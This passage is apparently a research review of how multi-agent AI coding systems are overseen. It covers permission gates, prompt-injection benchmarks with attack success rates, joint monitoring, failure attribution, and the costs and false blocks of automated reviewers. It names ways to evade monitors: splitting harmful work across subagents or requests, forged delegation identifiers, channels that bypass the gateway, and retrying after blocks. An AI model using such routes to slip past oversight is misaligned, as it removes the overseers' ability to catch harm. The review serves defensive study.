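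The second result concerns forbidden combinations of actions. Reading a confidential file and sending an email may each be acceptable, but doing both can leak the file. The gate keeps one history for the whole session, so it can refuse the email even if one subagent read the file and another tries to send the message. Brewer and Nash similarly tied the record of what an analyst had read to the analyst rather than to each program. Muruaga proves that no sequence of permitted actions can produce a forbidden outcome if every such outcome needs at least one pair on the list of forbidden pairs, the gate considers one request at a time, and the list doesn't change during the session.

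The first of those conditions is hard to meet. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of planted instructions, the gate stopped all 544 attempts to steal data, but 39.9% of them succeeded when Muruaga removed one pair from the list.

### How well the narrowing worked

Muruaga also used AgentDojo, in which agents do office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so that the test would not depend on whether a model falls for an attack.

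| Benchmark and attack | Succeeded without the gate | Succeeded with the gate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| InjecAgent, stealing data | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, direct harm through one action | 100% | 60.4% |
| AgentDojo, sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the domain | 0% |
| AgentDojo, destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo, manipulating records | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The gate did best against attacks that need a combination of actions, as the second theorem predicts. It did worst against single harmful actions within the agent's scope.

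With the protection, the agent completed the user's task less often across 949 pairs of a user task and an attack. The drop was 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person approved the actions that needed approval, and 13.9 points when the gate refused those actions outright. The gate finished 99% of its decisions within about a quarter of a millisecond.

These benchmarks provide little evidence about delegation because each involves an agent working alone. Muruaga ran Progent, another permission system, on the same AgentDojo tasks, and it also reduced successful attacks to zero while agents completed about as much work. Progent doesn't narrow rights from one agent to the next, so the benchmark can't show what narrowing adds. The evidence for narrowing comes from 99 scripted chains of two to eight handoffs, in which the gate always made the expected decision. This is good evidence that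 the code does what the design specifies, but weaker evidence of how it would perform against attackers, since the same person wrote the design and the tests.

One attack succeeded because the gate is designed to keep a history of only one session. An agent can therefore read a file in one session and send it in the next.

### A permitted deletion that nobody wanted

In the payments job, the old database could be deleted even if every step narrowed permissions correctly. The user is allowed to delete databases on the test server, and the orchestrator receives that right because testing is part of the job. The testing subagent loses access to the repository but keeps access to the test server, including the right to delete. The old database is on that server, so when the subagent asks to delete it, the agent, the resource and the type of action are all within scope.

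The list of forbidden combinations doesn't help much, because the deletion is a single action. Muruaga traced the four destructive attacks that survived in AgentDojo to a pair missing from the list, reading and deleting. Adding that pair would have stopped them, but unless someone made an exception, it would also stop any agent that had read something from deleting anything later in the session. The test suite could then no longer clean up after itself.

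The gate's last check comes closest to the user's intent. Whoever starts the session can declare its purpose, the resources and actions it needs, and anything off limits. The gate fixes this declaration before work begins and applies it to every agent. A limit the user states in conversation may not reach the testing subagent's reviewer, but a limit in the declaration would. If the declaration allowed agents to delete only databases whose names begin with `tmp_`, the gate would block the deletion of `payments_test_old`, however the orchestrator worded the order.

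But someone has to think of that limit before the session starts, and the check works with types of action. Of the 18 attacks in AgentDojo that got past the gate, 14 used the same type of action as the user's own task. Twelve of them created calendar events during tasks that involved similar changes. The unwanted deletion would also get past the gate if the declaration allowed the tests to delete databases without further limits. Muruaga acknowledges this limitation, writing that the design controls which authority agents can use, "not whether a single authorized action is the right one."

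A developer could narrow the subagent's rights further by giving it credentials that work only on databases it has created. This follows Hardy's approach of tying each right to a particular object. This restriction would protect the old database without anyone having to work out what the user wanted, and the tests could still run. It is probably the best protection available for a subagent with a well-defined job.

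But the same credentials would also block the deletion if the user had asked for it. The subagent would then have to request wider rights, and whoever decides on that request would need to see what the user originally wrote.

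## How can an overseer judge several agents together?

The user's request, the orchestrator's orders and the subagents' commands usually end up in separate records. An overseer who joins these records can judge the run as a whole and catch failures that someone reviewing a single agent could not. But the overseer first has to work out which actions belong together, and even reviewers with the complete record often blame the wrong step.

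### Harm that no single record contains

Suppose the orchestrator in the payments job starts two more subagents. One has to free up disk space and deletes the backups of the old test database, which is safe as long as the database exists. The other has to tidy the test server and deletes the database, which is safe as long as there is a backup. Together, the two deletions destroy the data. An overseer that checks each handoff separately, judging one order at a time, could reasonably allow both.

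Pramod and colleagues describe the same structure for a harmful request that someone has deliberately split up. If $h$ is the harmful goal and $q_1, \dots, q_k$ are the smaller requests, then

$$\bigcup_{i=1}^{k} q_i \models h \quad\text{and}\quad q_i \nvDash h \ \text{ for every } i$$

The symbol $\models$ means "is enough to achieve". The requests together achieve the goal, but no single one does. A user can send them to one agent in turn, or an orchestrator can give each one to a different subagent. The orchestrator then takes the user's place in each subagent's trajectory, which contains only one of the requests. A monitor that reads a single subagent's trajectory is therefore no better placed than one that reads a single message in an ordinary conversation.

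Pramod and colleagues tested this only with a single agent. The monitor missed far fewer split-up requests when it could read the earlier record. In *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, Hu and Wang (2026) found that monitors judging each part separately detected harm no better than chance when no single part carried a usable sign of it.

### How much the orchestrator's record reveals

The orchestrator's trajectory is a natural place to monitor because the orchestrator sends every $q_i$. The record already exists, doesn't need to be combined with other records, and lets a monitor read each order before a subagent acts on it. If the orchestrator had explicitly ordered both deletions, a careful reader of its trajectory could have noticed that the second removed the only remaining copy.

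In the example, though, the orchestrator asked only for free disk space and a tidy server. The subagents chose what to delete, and the orchestrator's record shows those choices only if the final reports mention them. By then the data is gone. Nesting leaves a similar gap in the record. If the testing subagent divides its work among subagents of its own, the detailed orders appear in its trajectory instead of the main orchestrator's. Agents that message each other directly leave further gaps. The orchestrator's record is therefore much more useful for detecting harmful orders than for detecting harm in how the subagents carry them out.

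Long before language models, researchers studied how many members of a team a monitor has to watch. *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring* (Kaminka and Tambe, 2000) called this the monitoring selectivity problem. It compared a centralised scheme that watched every agent with a simpler one in which the team's members watched only certain key agents. The centralised scheme had to accept some false alarms to avoid missing failures, while the simpler one detected all teamwork failures without false alarms.

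That result is encouraging for overseers who can't watch everything, but it concerns failures in known relationships between teammates, such as a shared plan. If an orchestrator divides the work in a new way for each request, the overseer has no list of those relationships, and it may be unclear which subagents are key.

### Which request caused this action?

To judge a run as a whole, an overseer needs to link each action to the request that led to it. This is difficult when several jobs share the same tools. Suppose two developers have agents working on the test server under the same service account, and the server's log contains a database deletion at 14:03. If both jobs were active at the time, the account name and timestamp aren't enough to identify which job deleted the database.

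An overseer can't reliably tell from timing alone which actions belong to the same job. Grouping everything that happened within two minutes can merge two jobs, while a five-second window can separate the actions of two subagents working on the same job. Session numbers are also unreliable, because each subagent may have its own session and a failed attempt may start a new one.

Mishra and Sharad (2026) prove in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* that if a log doesn't record delegations, meaning grants of authority from a user to an agent, then the same log can fit different ways of assigning events to delegations. No better analysis of the log can remove this ambiguity. In one of their examples, an agent makes five calls to a document store and a chat service. Grouping the calls by time gives one job, by tool gives two, and by chains of linked calls gives five.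 An investigator may still guess correctly from file names or other clues, but can't confirm the guess from the log.

Their remedy is to record the delegation when each action happens. A gateway between the agents and their tools does this as follows:

1. When a user gives an agent some work, the gateway creates an identifier for the delegation and ties it to the user's verified identity.
2. When the agent passes work to another agent, the gateway keeps the link between the new delegation and its parent.
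3. For every tool call, the gateway records the delegation, the agent, the tool and the kind of action, using common terms such as "read", "write" and "share".
4. If a call arrives without an identifier, the gateway marks it as unbound instead of guessing.

An investigator can then retrieve everything done under one request, including the work of subagents. For the deletion at 14:03, the links lead from the testing subagent's delegation to the orchestrator's, and then to one developer's request. This restores the connection that the handoff broke, although the investigator still has to look up what the developer wrote. The gateway doesn't judge intent, so if a planted instruction caused the deletion, the record attributes it to the same delegation as the rest of the job.

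The combined record also allows a simple check for drift. Mishra and Sharad describe an agent asked to summarise quarterly sales. It reads the sales spreadsheet and searches customer records, then reads a table of employees' pay and posts a detailed breakdown in a widely read channel. Their proposed detector lists the kinds of resource and action that a delegation and its descendants have used, and raises an alarm when the list grows significantly without a new approval. The detector would work equally well if a different subagent took each step. Their evaluation doesn't measure how often such alarms would be right.

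The evaluation measures how badly other methods group actions. Mishra and Sharad simulated logs in which many delegations overlapped. The table gives median results for two of their three kinds of work.

| How the method groups actions | Parallel subtasks: share of a delegation's actions found | Parallel subtasks: possible groupings | Repeated attempts: share found | Repeated attempts: possible groupings |
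| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By chains of linked calls | 6% | 1 | 4% | 1 |
| By time | 100% | 169 | 100% | 130 |
| By linked calls, time, user, agent and tool | 100% | 1,543 | 100% | 1,107 |

Grouping by linked calls did poorly because a typical delegation consisted of 35 separate chains when subtasks ran in parallel, and 55 when the agent kept retrying. Grouping by time usually found all of a delegation's actions, but left many possible groupings. Its 100% score also overstates how well it worked. The evaluation didn't measure how many unrelated actions each group contained, so a method that put every action into one group would also score 100%.

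In the third kind of work, agents delegated to other agents. All three methods had a median of 100% there, but only because each delegation in the simulation happened to have a single connected chain. Grouping by time still left 10,856 possibilities.

The gateway was bound to score perfectly because it also supplied the correct answers. The simulation is therefore evidence that the alternatives fail, but little evidence of how reliably a real gateway would work. The perfect scores also apply only to calls that pass through the gateway, a share set at 80% in the simulation. In a small deployment with real tool calls, the gateway added 247 bytes to each record and less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of calls.

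### Rules for the whole run

Once software can connect the actions of several agents, it can check rules that apply to those actions together. *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu, 2026) calls such rules contracts. For every step, the system records which agent acted, in what role, what it did, what result it got and where its information came from. A step contract tests one of these records, and a trace contract tests the run so far.

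One of their contracts requires a verification step shortly before any external action with side effects. In the payments job, one subagent might verify a deletion and another carry it out, so neither agent's record alone would be enough to check the rule. A gate with access to the joint record could enforce it, as it could other rules about the order of actions.

Another contract requires progress. Let $\Phi(s_t)$ measure the work left at step $t$, for example the number of unfinished subtasks, pending approvals and active retries. The run has stalled if it hasn't ended and, over a window of $w$ steps,

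$$\Phi(s_{t+1}) \ge \Phi(s_t) \quad \text{for every } t \in [k,\, k+w]$$

This could catch two subagents that keep passing the same problem back to each other. Each handoff looks normal, but the amount of unfinished work never falls. As with other duties, blocking an action can't produce progress, so the system has to replan, stop the run or ask a person. A single hard subtask could also cause a false alarm if it takes longer than the window allows. Paduraru and colleagues report no experiments, so we don't yet know how common such false alarms would be.

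When a run breaks a contract, the system identifies the first step that broke it and stores what developers need to replay the run. The mistake may have begun before that step. If a subagent deletes the old test database without verification, the contract fails at the delete command, but the mistake may have begun with the orchestrator's order.

### Who made the mistake, and when?

Tracing a failed run back to its origin is known as failure attribution. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave it a precise definition and a benchmark, Who&When. Suppose a run $\tau$ has failed. Let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the run that would have followed if agent $i$ had acted correctly at step $t$, and let $Z$ be 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one. The mistake to find is the earliest one whose correction would have saved the run:

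$$(i^*, t^*) = \arg\min_{(i,t)\in C(\tau)} t, \qquad C(\tau) = \{(i,t) : Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0\}$$

Agent accuracy is the share of runs in which a reviewer names the right agent, and step accuracy is the share in which it names the right step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that agent accuracy is the coarser measure. An agent may act many times in a run, so a reviewer can name the right agent but the wrong step.

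Who&When contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems that tried to answer research questions, often with web browsers and files. Some runs come from automatically assembled teams and have at most 10 steps. The others come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and have up to 130 steps. Three experts spent about 84 hours finding the decisive mistakes and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers. They also had to imagine how each run would have gone if the mistake had been corrected. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) offers a newer set of 220 failed runs from systems that researchers can rerun to test such corrections.

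Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, on Who&When. The results here are averages over both parts of the benchmark, including runs where the model was and wasn't given the correct answer to the question.

| Method | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read the whole record and answer once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Judge one step at a time and stop at the first mistake | 32.1% | 14.2% |
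| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

Reading the whole record helped the model name the agent, but it then found the step less often than random guessing would. Judging one step at a time had the opposite effect, so no single method scored best on both tasks. On the longest records, accuracy at finding the step fell to nearly zero.

Reviewers have improved considerably since then. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) uses a model called Jev, which chooses among fixed answers and gives a probability for each. Jev first estimates which earlier steps each step relied on. For the most likely links, it then judges whether the later step used the earlier one faithfully, introduced an error, passed one on or corrected one. Finally, it reviews the full record with these findings and selects the decisive step, which may be one it didn't flag earlier.

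The second stage matters because an error can pass through several agents. In one run, a program correctly calculated that the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart were Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the agent that gave the final answer repeated the mistake.

Guo and colleagues compared eight methods on 1,228 failed runs. All eight methods used Jev, and none had access to the correct answers. The table shows two of the methods. Researchers inserted the errors in the last three sets.

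| Failed runs | Reading once: agent | Reading once: step | BLADE: agent | BLADE: step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automatically assembled teams, natural errors | 64.3% | 50.0% | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| Magentic-One, natural errors | 50.0% | 24.1% | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Magentic-One, inserted errors | 80.4% | 78.7% | 84.0% | 80.9% |
| DyLAN (agents that debate), inserted errors | 59.9% | 52.6% | 59.2% | 56.6% |
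| MetaGPT (agents in a pipeline), inserted errors | 46.9% | 54.3% | 65.4% | 65.4% |

BLADE raised average step accuracy across the five sets from 52.0% to 57.6% (95% confidence interval for the gain: 2.8 to 8.6 percentage points). But most of the progress since 2025 seems to come from the underlying model. On the automatically assembled teams, GPT-4o reached a step accuracy of 13.5% when it read the record once without the correct answer, while Jev reached 50.0%, and BLADE's extra stages added another 4 points. The two studies prepared the records differently, so the comparison is approximate.

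The difference between natural and inserted errors matters more for oversight. For Magentic-One, BLADE found 80.9% of the inserted mistakes but only 31.0% of the natural ones. Inserted mistakes may stand out from an otherwise sensible run. Run length also matters, since step accuracy on inserted errors fell to 56.1% in runs with more than seven agent steps. BLADE's intermediate findings were also less useful on natural errors. The steps it flagged for introducing an error were decisive in 59.5% of cases with inserted errors in Magentic-One, but in only 11.9% of cases on Who&When.

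Other methods from 2026 use models trained for the task. *ASCon* (2026) reports average scores of 81.6% for agents and 63.9% for steps. These are higher than BLADE's averages (66.8% and 57.6%) but come from a different benchmark. *StepFinder* (2026) reports step accuracy more than three times that of the best language-model method it tested on the Magentic-One runs in Who&When. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also found that step accuracy was well below agent accuracy for every method it compared.

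I would use these methods to show a person where to start reading, but not to decide automatically which agent to shut down. They are more dependable across many runs than on a single one. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, all three methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures in Magentic-One, even though they were often wrong about individual runs. That is enough for a developer to decide which subagent to improve first.

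All these benchmarks also start from runs already known to have failed. The payments job might look like a success, with the tests passed and the pull request open, so nobody would search for the faulty step until they needed the database.

### Team size as a choice about oversight

An overseer who can't judge a team well enough could also make the team smaller. Korok Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, studies this choice with a model from economics. A designer employs $n$ identical agents, and each chooses an effort $e_i$ that costs it $\tfrac{1}{2}ce_i^2$. The designer can't see individual efforts and has only one noisy measure of the team's output:

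$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0,\, G(n)\sigma^2)$$

The noise grows faster than the team, because $G$ is convex. Each agent receives a fixed payment plus a bonus $b$ for every unit of $y$. If $q$ is the value of a unit of output and $r$ is the agents' aversion to risk, the best bonus for a given team size is

$$b(n) = \frac{q}{1 + rcG(n)\sigma^2}$$

When measurement gets worse, a designer with a fixed team has to weaken the bonus, but one who can also change the team's size does better to shrink the team. If $G(n) = An^{\gamma}$, with $\gamma > 1$, only the best team size changes, and the best bonus stays at $q(\gamma-1)/\gamma$ however noisy the measure is. For example, with $\gamma = 2$, doubling $\sigma$ halves the best team size and leaves the bonus at $q/2$.

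Ray then adds a supervising agent that can spend effort to make the team's measure more precise. The supervisor also needs a reward, because its effort is costly and the designer can't observe it. The main result still holds, and a better supervisor makes a larger team worthwhile. For a fixed team, a supervisor is most valuable when the noise is moderate. With little noise, a simple automatic measure is enough, and with a lot, motivating the supervisor costs too much. In the model, it is also best to pair the best supervisors with the best workers, although weak workers might seem to need them more.

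The model is about effort, so we can't use it to work out how many agents a monitor can watch for harmful acts. Its agents work harder for a larger bonus, but a coding harness doesn't use bonuses to get work from a subagent. Its measure of output also doesn't account for unwanted deletions. But in the model, the designer can adjust the number of agents when monitoring is poor. In the payments job, one subagent could both edit the code and run the tests, which would leave one fewer handoff to check.

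### Obstacles to a joint record

The first obstacle is the amount of text a monitor has to read. Suppose a monitor rereads everything so far whenever an agent acts, and four agents take 100 actions each. If the monitor reviews each agent's trajectory separately, it reads about 20,000 actions in total, counting repeats. If it reviews them as one record of 400 actions, it reads about 80,000. Pramod and colleagues note that the difference is usually smaller in practice, because monitors needn't judge every message and messages vary in length.

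A monitor can also examine only some of the links between steps. BLADE examined 13% to 23% as many links as an exhaustive version did, and its step accuracy was equal or better on all three sets of runs in that comparison. This supports choosing links by relevance, at least when a reviewer already knows that the run has failed. A live monitor would have to choose links before anyone knew whether something was wrong.

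Agents are harder to judge together when different companies own them. Pramod and colleagues treat an outside company's agent as a black box, because the user's side can see only the messages exchanged with it. Delegation identifiers help only if the outside company's systems pass them on and share the resulting records. The two companies would have to agree to this beforehand.

Failing that, an overseer can try to infer what the agent is doing from its messages. *Monitoring Teams by Overhearing* (Kaminka, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) took this approach because deployed agents couldn't be relied on to report their state. But this doesn't work if the testing agent's messages never mention the old database.

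The overseer may also not know which agents belong together. A delegation identifier connects the agents that serve one request, so someone who splits a harmful project across several requests gets a different identifier for each. Mishra and Sharad list this among the ways an insider might evade their system, along with forged identifiers and channels that bypass the gateway. Grouping requests by user account would reconnect some of them, but not those made through different accounts or different companies' products. It would also put a month of unrelated jobs into the same record, where the monitor would have to find the few actions that matter.

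## How do costs and errors add up over a long run?

At launch, auto mode's reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless tool calls. At that rate, a job with hundreds of checked calls is likely to have at least one wrong block. How much this matters depends mostly on what happens after the block.

### The chance of at least one false block

Let $f$ be the chance that a gate blocks a harmless call, and suppose that its errors are independent. The gate handles one call correctly with probability $1-f$, and $N$ calls in a row with probability $(1-f)^N$. The chance of at least one false block is therefore

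$$P = 1-(1-f)^N$$

| Checked calls | Chance of at least one false block at $f$ = 0.4% | Average number of false blocks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 33% | 0.4 |
| 500 | 87% | 2 |
| 1,000 | 98% | 4 |

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) also measures false alarms as the probability that a monitor raises an alarm at any step of a safe sequence.

$N$ counts only the calls that the gate checks. If it checked all 400 calls in the payments job, the chance would be 80%. In the snapshot of Codex use inside OpenAI, only 7.2% of actions reached the reviewer. At that rate the payments job would have about 29 reviews, and Auto-review's false positive rate of 0.9% would give a 23% chance of a false block. OpenAI advises users with too many routine reviews to adjust the sandbox first, by adding specific folders and narrow command rules. This lowers $N$, but the calls that the new settings allow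 run without review.

Real errors are not quite independent. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, Raghav (2026) had one agent press another for up to 20 rounds to reveal a secret, such as a deployment token. A probe read the second agent's internal signals and scored each call before that agent wrote anything. Raghav set the alarm threshold so that the probe flagged 5% of calls in harmless control episodes. Episodes in which the second agent always refused had a median of 23 scored calls, so the formula predicts at least one alarm in 69% of them. The actual share was 59%, because the alarms clustered in certain episodes.

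### What a false block costs

Suppose that every false block ended the job and the user had to start again from the beginning. The average number of checked calls needed to get through $N$ in a row without a false block is

$$\frac{(1-f)^{-N}-1}{f}$$

With $f$ at 0.4%, a job of 500 calls would take about 1,600 calls on average, and a job of 1,000 would take about 13,500. At the same single-call error rate, the job of 1,000 would take about 1,004 calls if the agent could instead replace each blocked call with another one.

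At worst, the user has to restart a stopped job from scratch, though they can often resume it. Even then, if an agent stops at midnight and nobody notices until morning, the user loses a night of running time. Anthropic gives this lost time as a reason for letting the agent continue after a block. Retrying doesn't always work, though. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable alternative in more than half of cases, which leaves a substantial share for the user to handle.

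A monitor that stops the whole job needs a much stricter threshold than one that only flags calls for review. At the lenient threshold, Raghav's probe caught 82% of the calls that leaked the secret. At a threshold strict enough to stop only about one in 20 of the episodes in which the agent refused, it caught 21%.

Auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row. If errors were independent, the chance of wrongly blocking three particular calls in a row would be $0.004^3$, or about one in 16 million. Three consecutive blocks therefore almost always have a common cause. The agent may be persisting with something it shouldn't do, or the reviewer may be missing information. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean the reviewer lacks context about the user's infrastructure. When auto mode launched, an unattended run ended at this limit. In current versions, the agent keeps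 working in an unattended run, but the blocked action doesn't run.

### Why most blocks can be wrong

Suppose that one tool call in 10,000 is dangerous, and that a gate has the error rates auto mode had at launch: 0.4% false positives and 17% false negatives. Out of 10,000 calls, the gate blocks about 40 of the 9,999 harmless ones and has an 83% chance of blocking the dangerous one. Over many such runs, only about 2% of its blocks are correct.

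If $\pi$ is the share of calls that are dangerous and $m$ is the false negative rate, then

$$\text{share of blocks that are correct} = \frac{\pi(1-m)}{\pi(1-m)+(1-\pi)f}$$

The share of blocks that are correct rises to 17% when one call in 1,000 is dangerous, and to 68% when one in 100 is. Better detection hardly helps when dangerous calls are rare. At one in 10,000, only 2.4% of the gate's blocks would be correct even if it caught every dangerous call. For half its blocks to be correct at that frequency, the gate would need a false positive rate of about 0.008%, roughly 50 times lower than its current rate.

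One in 10,000 is an assumption, but a similar rate has been measured in computer security. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites measurements from one large operation in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. Other software had already flagged those alerts as suspicious, so the analysts who sort them face the same odds as the gate in the example.

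Whether 2% is acceptable depends on who deals with the blocks. If the agent does, the gate causes about 48 retries for each dangerous call it stops. That can be worthwhile. In one incident that Anthropic describes, auto mode stopped an agent from killing processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and from making deletions that would have torn down training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. But if a person has to examine every block, they read about 49 to find one real danger, and may start approving the blocked calls out of habit.

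The share of correct alarms in a benchmark doesn't carry over to ordinary work either. In Raghav's test, about 2% of all scored calls were leaks, and 24% of the calls that the probe flagged were leaks. With the same error rates but only one leak in 10,000 calls, about one alarm in 670 would be real.

### When a second or third check helps

Suppose three checks review the same dangerous action and each misses it 17% of the time. If their misses are independent, all three miss it with probability $0.17^3$, or about 0.5%. The extra checks also raise the rate of false blocks, from 0.4% of harmless calls with one check to about 1.2% with three.

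The improvement is much smaller if the checks lack the same information. Let $u$ be the share of dangerous actions that none of them can recognise from what they read, and let $v$ be the chance that a check misses any other dangerous action. One check misses $u+(1-u)v$ of the dangerous actions, while three together miss

$$u+(1-u)v^3$$

If one check misses 17% and $u$ is 10%, then $v$ is about 8%, and three checks still miss about 10%. If missing information explains the whole 17%, the second and third checks catch nothing more. In the payments job, three reviews of the testing subagent's history would all lack the user's original request.

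People and models can also miss the same things. In Anthropic's tester study, the testers stopped only six of the commands that auto mode missed. They would have stopped about 16 if their errors had been independent of auto mode's.

Raghav tried to reduce false alarms by stopping an agent only when the probe and a text-based check of the same input both flagged a call. With at most one in 20 refusing episodes stopped, the best such pair caught 9 of 38 leaking episodes, and the probe alone caught 10. Raghav therefore recommends sending alarms to a reviewer with different information, such as a person, or to a check that reads the drafted reply.

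Retries can also weaken the gate, because an agent pursuing a dangerous action can try again after a block, just as an agent blocked by mistake can. If the gate misses each attempt independently 17% of the time, the chance that at least one of three attempts gets through is $1-0.83^3$, or 43%. It therefore matters that Claude Code and Codex both limit the number of blocks and tell the agent not to work around them.

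### What the checks use up

A kernel check uses processor time and no model tokens. It slowed agent work by a few percent in ActPlane's own tests, but by much more in tests with programs that do little except open files. A model that reviews tool calls uses tokens and makes the agent wait. In auto mode, each check sends the proposed action and part of the transcript, and adds a round trip to the server. Most of this overhead comes from shell commands and network operations.

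Anthropic stopped charging subscribers on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for these tokens in August 2026, so it now bears the cost itself. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a customer complained that Auto-review made up a surprisingly large share of 12,092 turns in a month. This is one unverified report, and the share of turns may overstate the share of the bill, since a review may be much shorter than a coding turn.

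Human attention is usually scarcer. At ten seconds each, the 720 requests in the Codex snapshot would have taken someone two hours to answer. The agent would also have waited whenever that person was away. With Auto-review, only three of those requests ended with a question to the user.

Reviewing less often saves tokens but wastes more work when something goes wrong. Suppose a monitor reviews the trajectory after every $k$ calls, and each review costs as much as $c$ ordinary calls. At each call there is a probability $e$ that the agent makes a mistake that spoils all its later work. The mistake goes unnoticed for about $k/2$ calls on average, so the cost per call is roughly

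$$\frac{c}{k}+\frac{ek}{2}, \qquad \text{which is lowest at } k=\sqrt{2c/e}$$

If a review costs as much as two calls, the best interval between reviews is 20 calls when one call in 100 starts such a mistake, and 200 calls when one in 10,000 does. The calculation assumes that a review always detects the mistake and that wasted work is the only loss. It doesn't apply to the deletion of the old test database, because an alarm even one call later would be too late.

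### Cheap filters before careful review

A deployer can reduce the cost of careful review by running a cheaper check first and reviewing only the calls it flags. If the check costs $c_1$ per call, the review costs $c_2$, and the check flags a share $p$ of calls, the average cost per call is $c_1+pc_2$. Auto mode's first stage flags 8.5% of harmless calls. If its careful second stage cost ten times as much as the first, the two stages together would cost less than a fifth as much as running the second stage on every call.

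The saving depends on which calls go on to the second check. In *AgentTrust*, Yang (2026) built a gate with 170 fixed rules and tested it with and without a language model, DeepSeek-V3. The combined version accepts a block from the rules at once. It sends every other action to the model and takes the more severe of the two verdicts. The table gives results for 300 single actions, counting warnings on harmless actions as false positives.

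| Check | False positive rate | False negative rate | Median delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules | 2.3% | 5.4% | 1.7 ms |
| Model | 7.5% | 2.3% | 1,345 ms |
| Rules, then model | 9.0% | 0.8% | 1,461 ms |

AgentTrust's second check has the opposite effect from auto mode's second stage. It can only make a verdict stricter, so it reduces misses but adds false alarms. Over 100 checked calls, a 9% false positive rate would make at least one false alarm almost certain. The rate in ordinary work is probably lower, because Yang paired harmless actions with similar dangerous ones.

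On a second set of 630 actions, the combined gate had a median delay of only 8.6 ms, but this understates the delay in ordinary work. More than half of the 630 actions were dangerous, and the rules blocked many of them immediately. Actions that went on to the model took about 1.6 seconds each on average. In ordinary work nearly every call is harmless, so nearly all of them would go to the model and take that long.

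A deployer could instead consult the model only when the rules give a warning or are inconclusive. In a small trial, this kept about 80% of the reduction in misses with about 30% of the increase in false positives. Yang wrote the rules, labelled the 300 actions, and added rules after seeing failures on the larger set, so new commands would probably produce more misses.

### Reusing earlier judgements

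A reviewer that rereads a growing record at every step pays for the same text many times. AgentTrust can reuse earlier work in one of three ways:

1. If the request is identical to an earlier one, it returns the earlier verdict without calling the model.
2. If less than 20% of the text has changed, and only at the end, it sends the model the new text and a summary of the previous verdict.
3. Otherwise, it sends the whole record again.

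Yang estimated the saving with 100 simulated sessions of 50 turns each. The second method handled 88.6% of the checks, the third handled the rest, and no request was identical to an earlier one. Estimated token use fell by 87.1%.

The simulation estimated tokens from text length and never called a model, so it didn't test whether the judgements stay correct. They might not, because an old detail might not matter until the agent proposes a new action. In the payments job, an early summary might describe the request as a routine library upgrade and leave out that the user never mentioned databases. The prompt for the second method also tells the model not to analyse the earlier material again.

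### Stepping in only at selected moments

A supervisor can also stay inactive until something looks wrong. In *Stop Wasting Your Tokens*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) present SupervisorAgent, which monitors a group of agents with a filter that doesn't use a language model. The filter checks for errors, repetitive behaviour and very long tool outputs. When it finds one, a language model reads the overall task, the agent's own task and its recent actions. The model can then let the agent continue, give it advice, correct or shorten the tool output, or start another agent to verify a fact.

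On GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, SupervisorAgent reduced the tokens used by the Smolagent framework by 29.68%, while the success rate stayed at 50.91%. That reduction accounts for the supervisor's own tokens, which made up 15.45% of the total. The supervisor added less than a minute and a half to each task. Shortening long tool outputs produced nearly half of the reduction, which fell to 15.96% without that function.

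A later version of the paper tests SupervisorAgent with two more frameworks, OAgents and AWorld, on the 30 GAIA tasks that used the most tokens. With SupervisorAgent, OAgents used 39.36% fewer tokens and solved the same share of tasks. AWorld with SupervisorAgent used 36.54% fewer tokens than AWorld with its own checking agent, but about 45% more than AWorld without any supervision. It solved 11 of the 30 tasks, compared with 7 for the unsupervised version.

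*LogAct* (2026) reports a similar benefit from periodic supervision. A coordinator and six subagents added type annotations to a large Python codebase. When an extra agent regularly inspected their records and sent them useful information, the team completed 17% more work in the same time with 41% fewer tokens. This was partly because the supervisor passed on fixes that each subagent would otherwise have had to discover for itself.

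These experiments measure efficiency, not safety. Deleting the old test database would probably not trigger SupervisorAgent's filter, because a successful deletion causes no error, takes one command and returns little text. A safety filter needs different triggers, such as any deletion of something the agents didn't create.

### What organisations report

Most accounts of everyday use come from the companies that sell the agents. For *Running auto mode in production*, Anthropic's Vorwerck (2026) interviewed staff at three customers: Nuro (self-driving technology), Gusto (software for small businesses) and Garner Health (healthcare technology).

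Few of the claims rest on measurements. A team at Gusto found at least one denial in about 10% of session transcripts since mid-May 2026. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the reviewer is useful, but the count doesn't show how many denials were correct. If every denial were a mistake, and mistakes occurred independently at the 0.4% rate, sessions with about 26 checked calls each would produce the same 10% figure.

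Anthropic also found that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default, as expected, because auto mode removes most of the prompts that used to interrupt it. Business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, but they may have been more active to begin with. Within OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. None of these figures measures how much harm got through.

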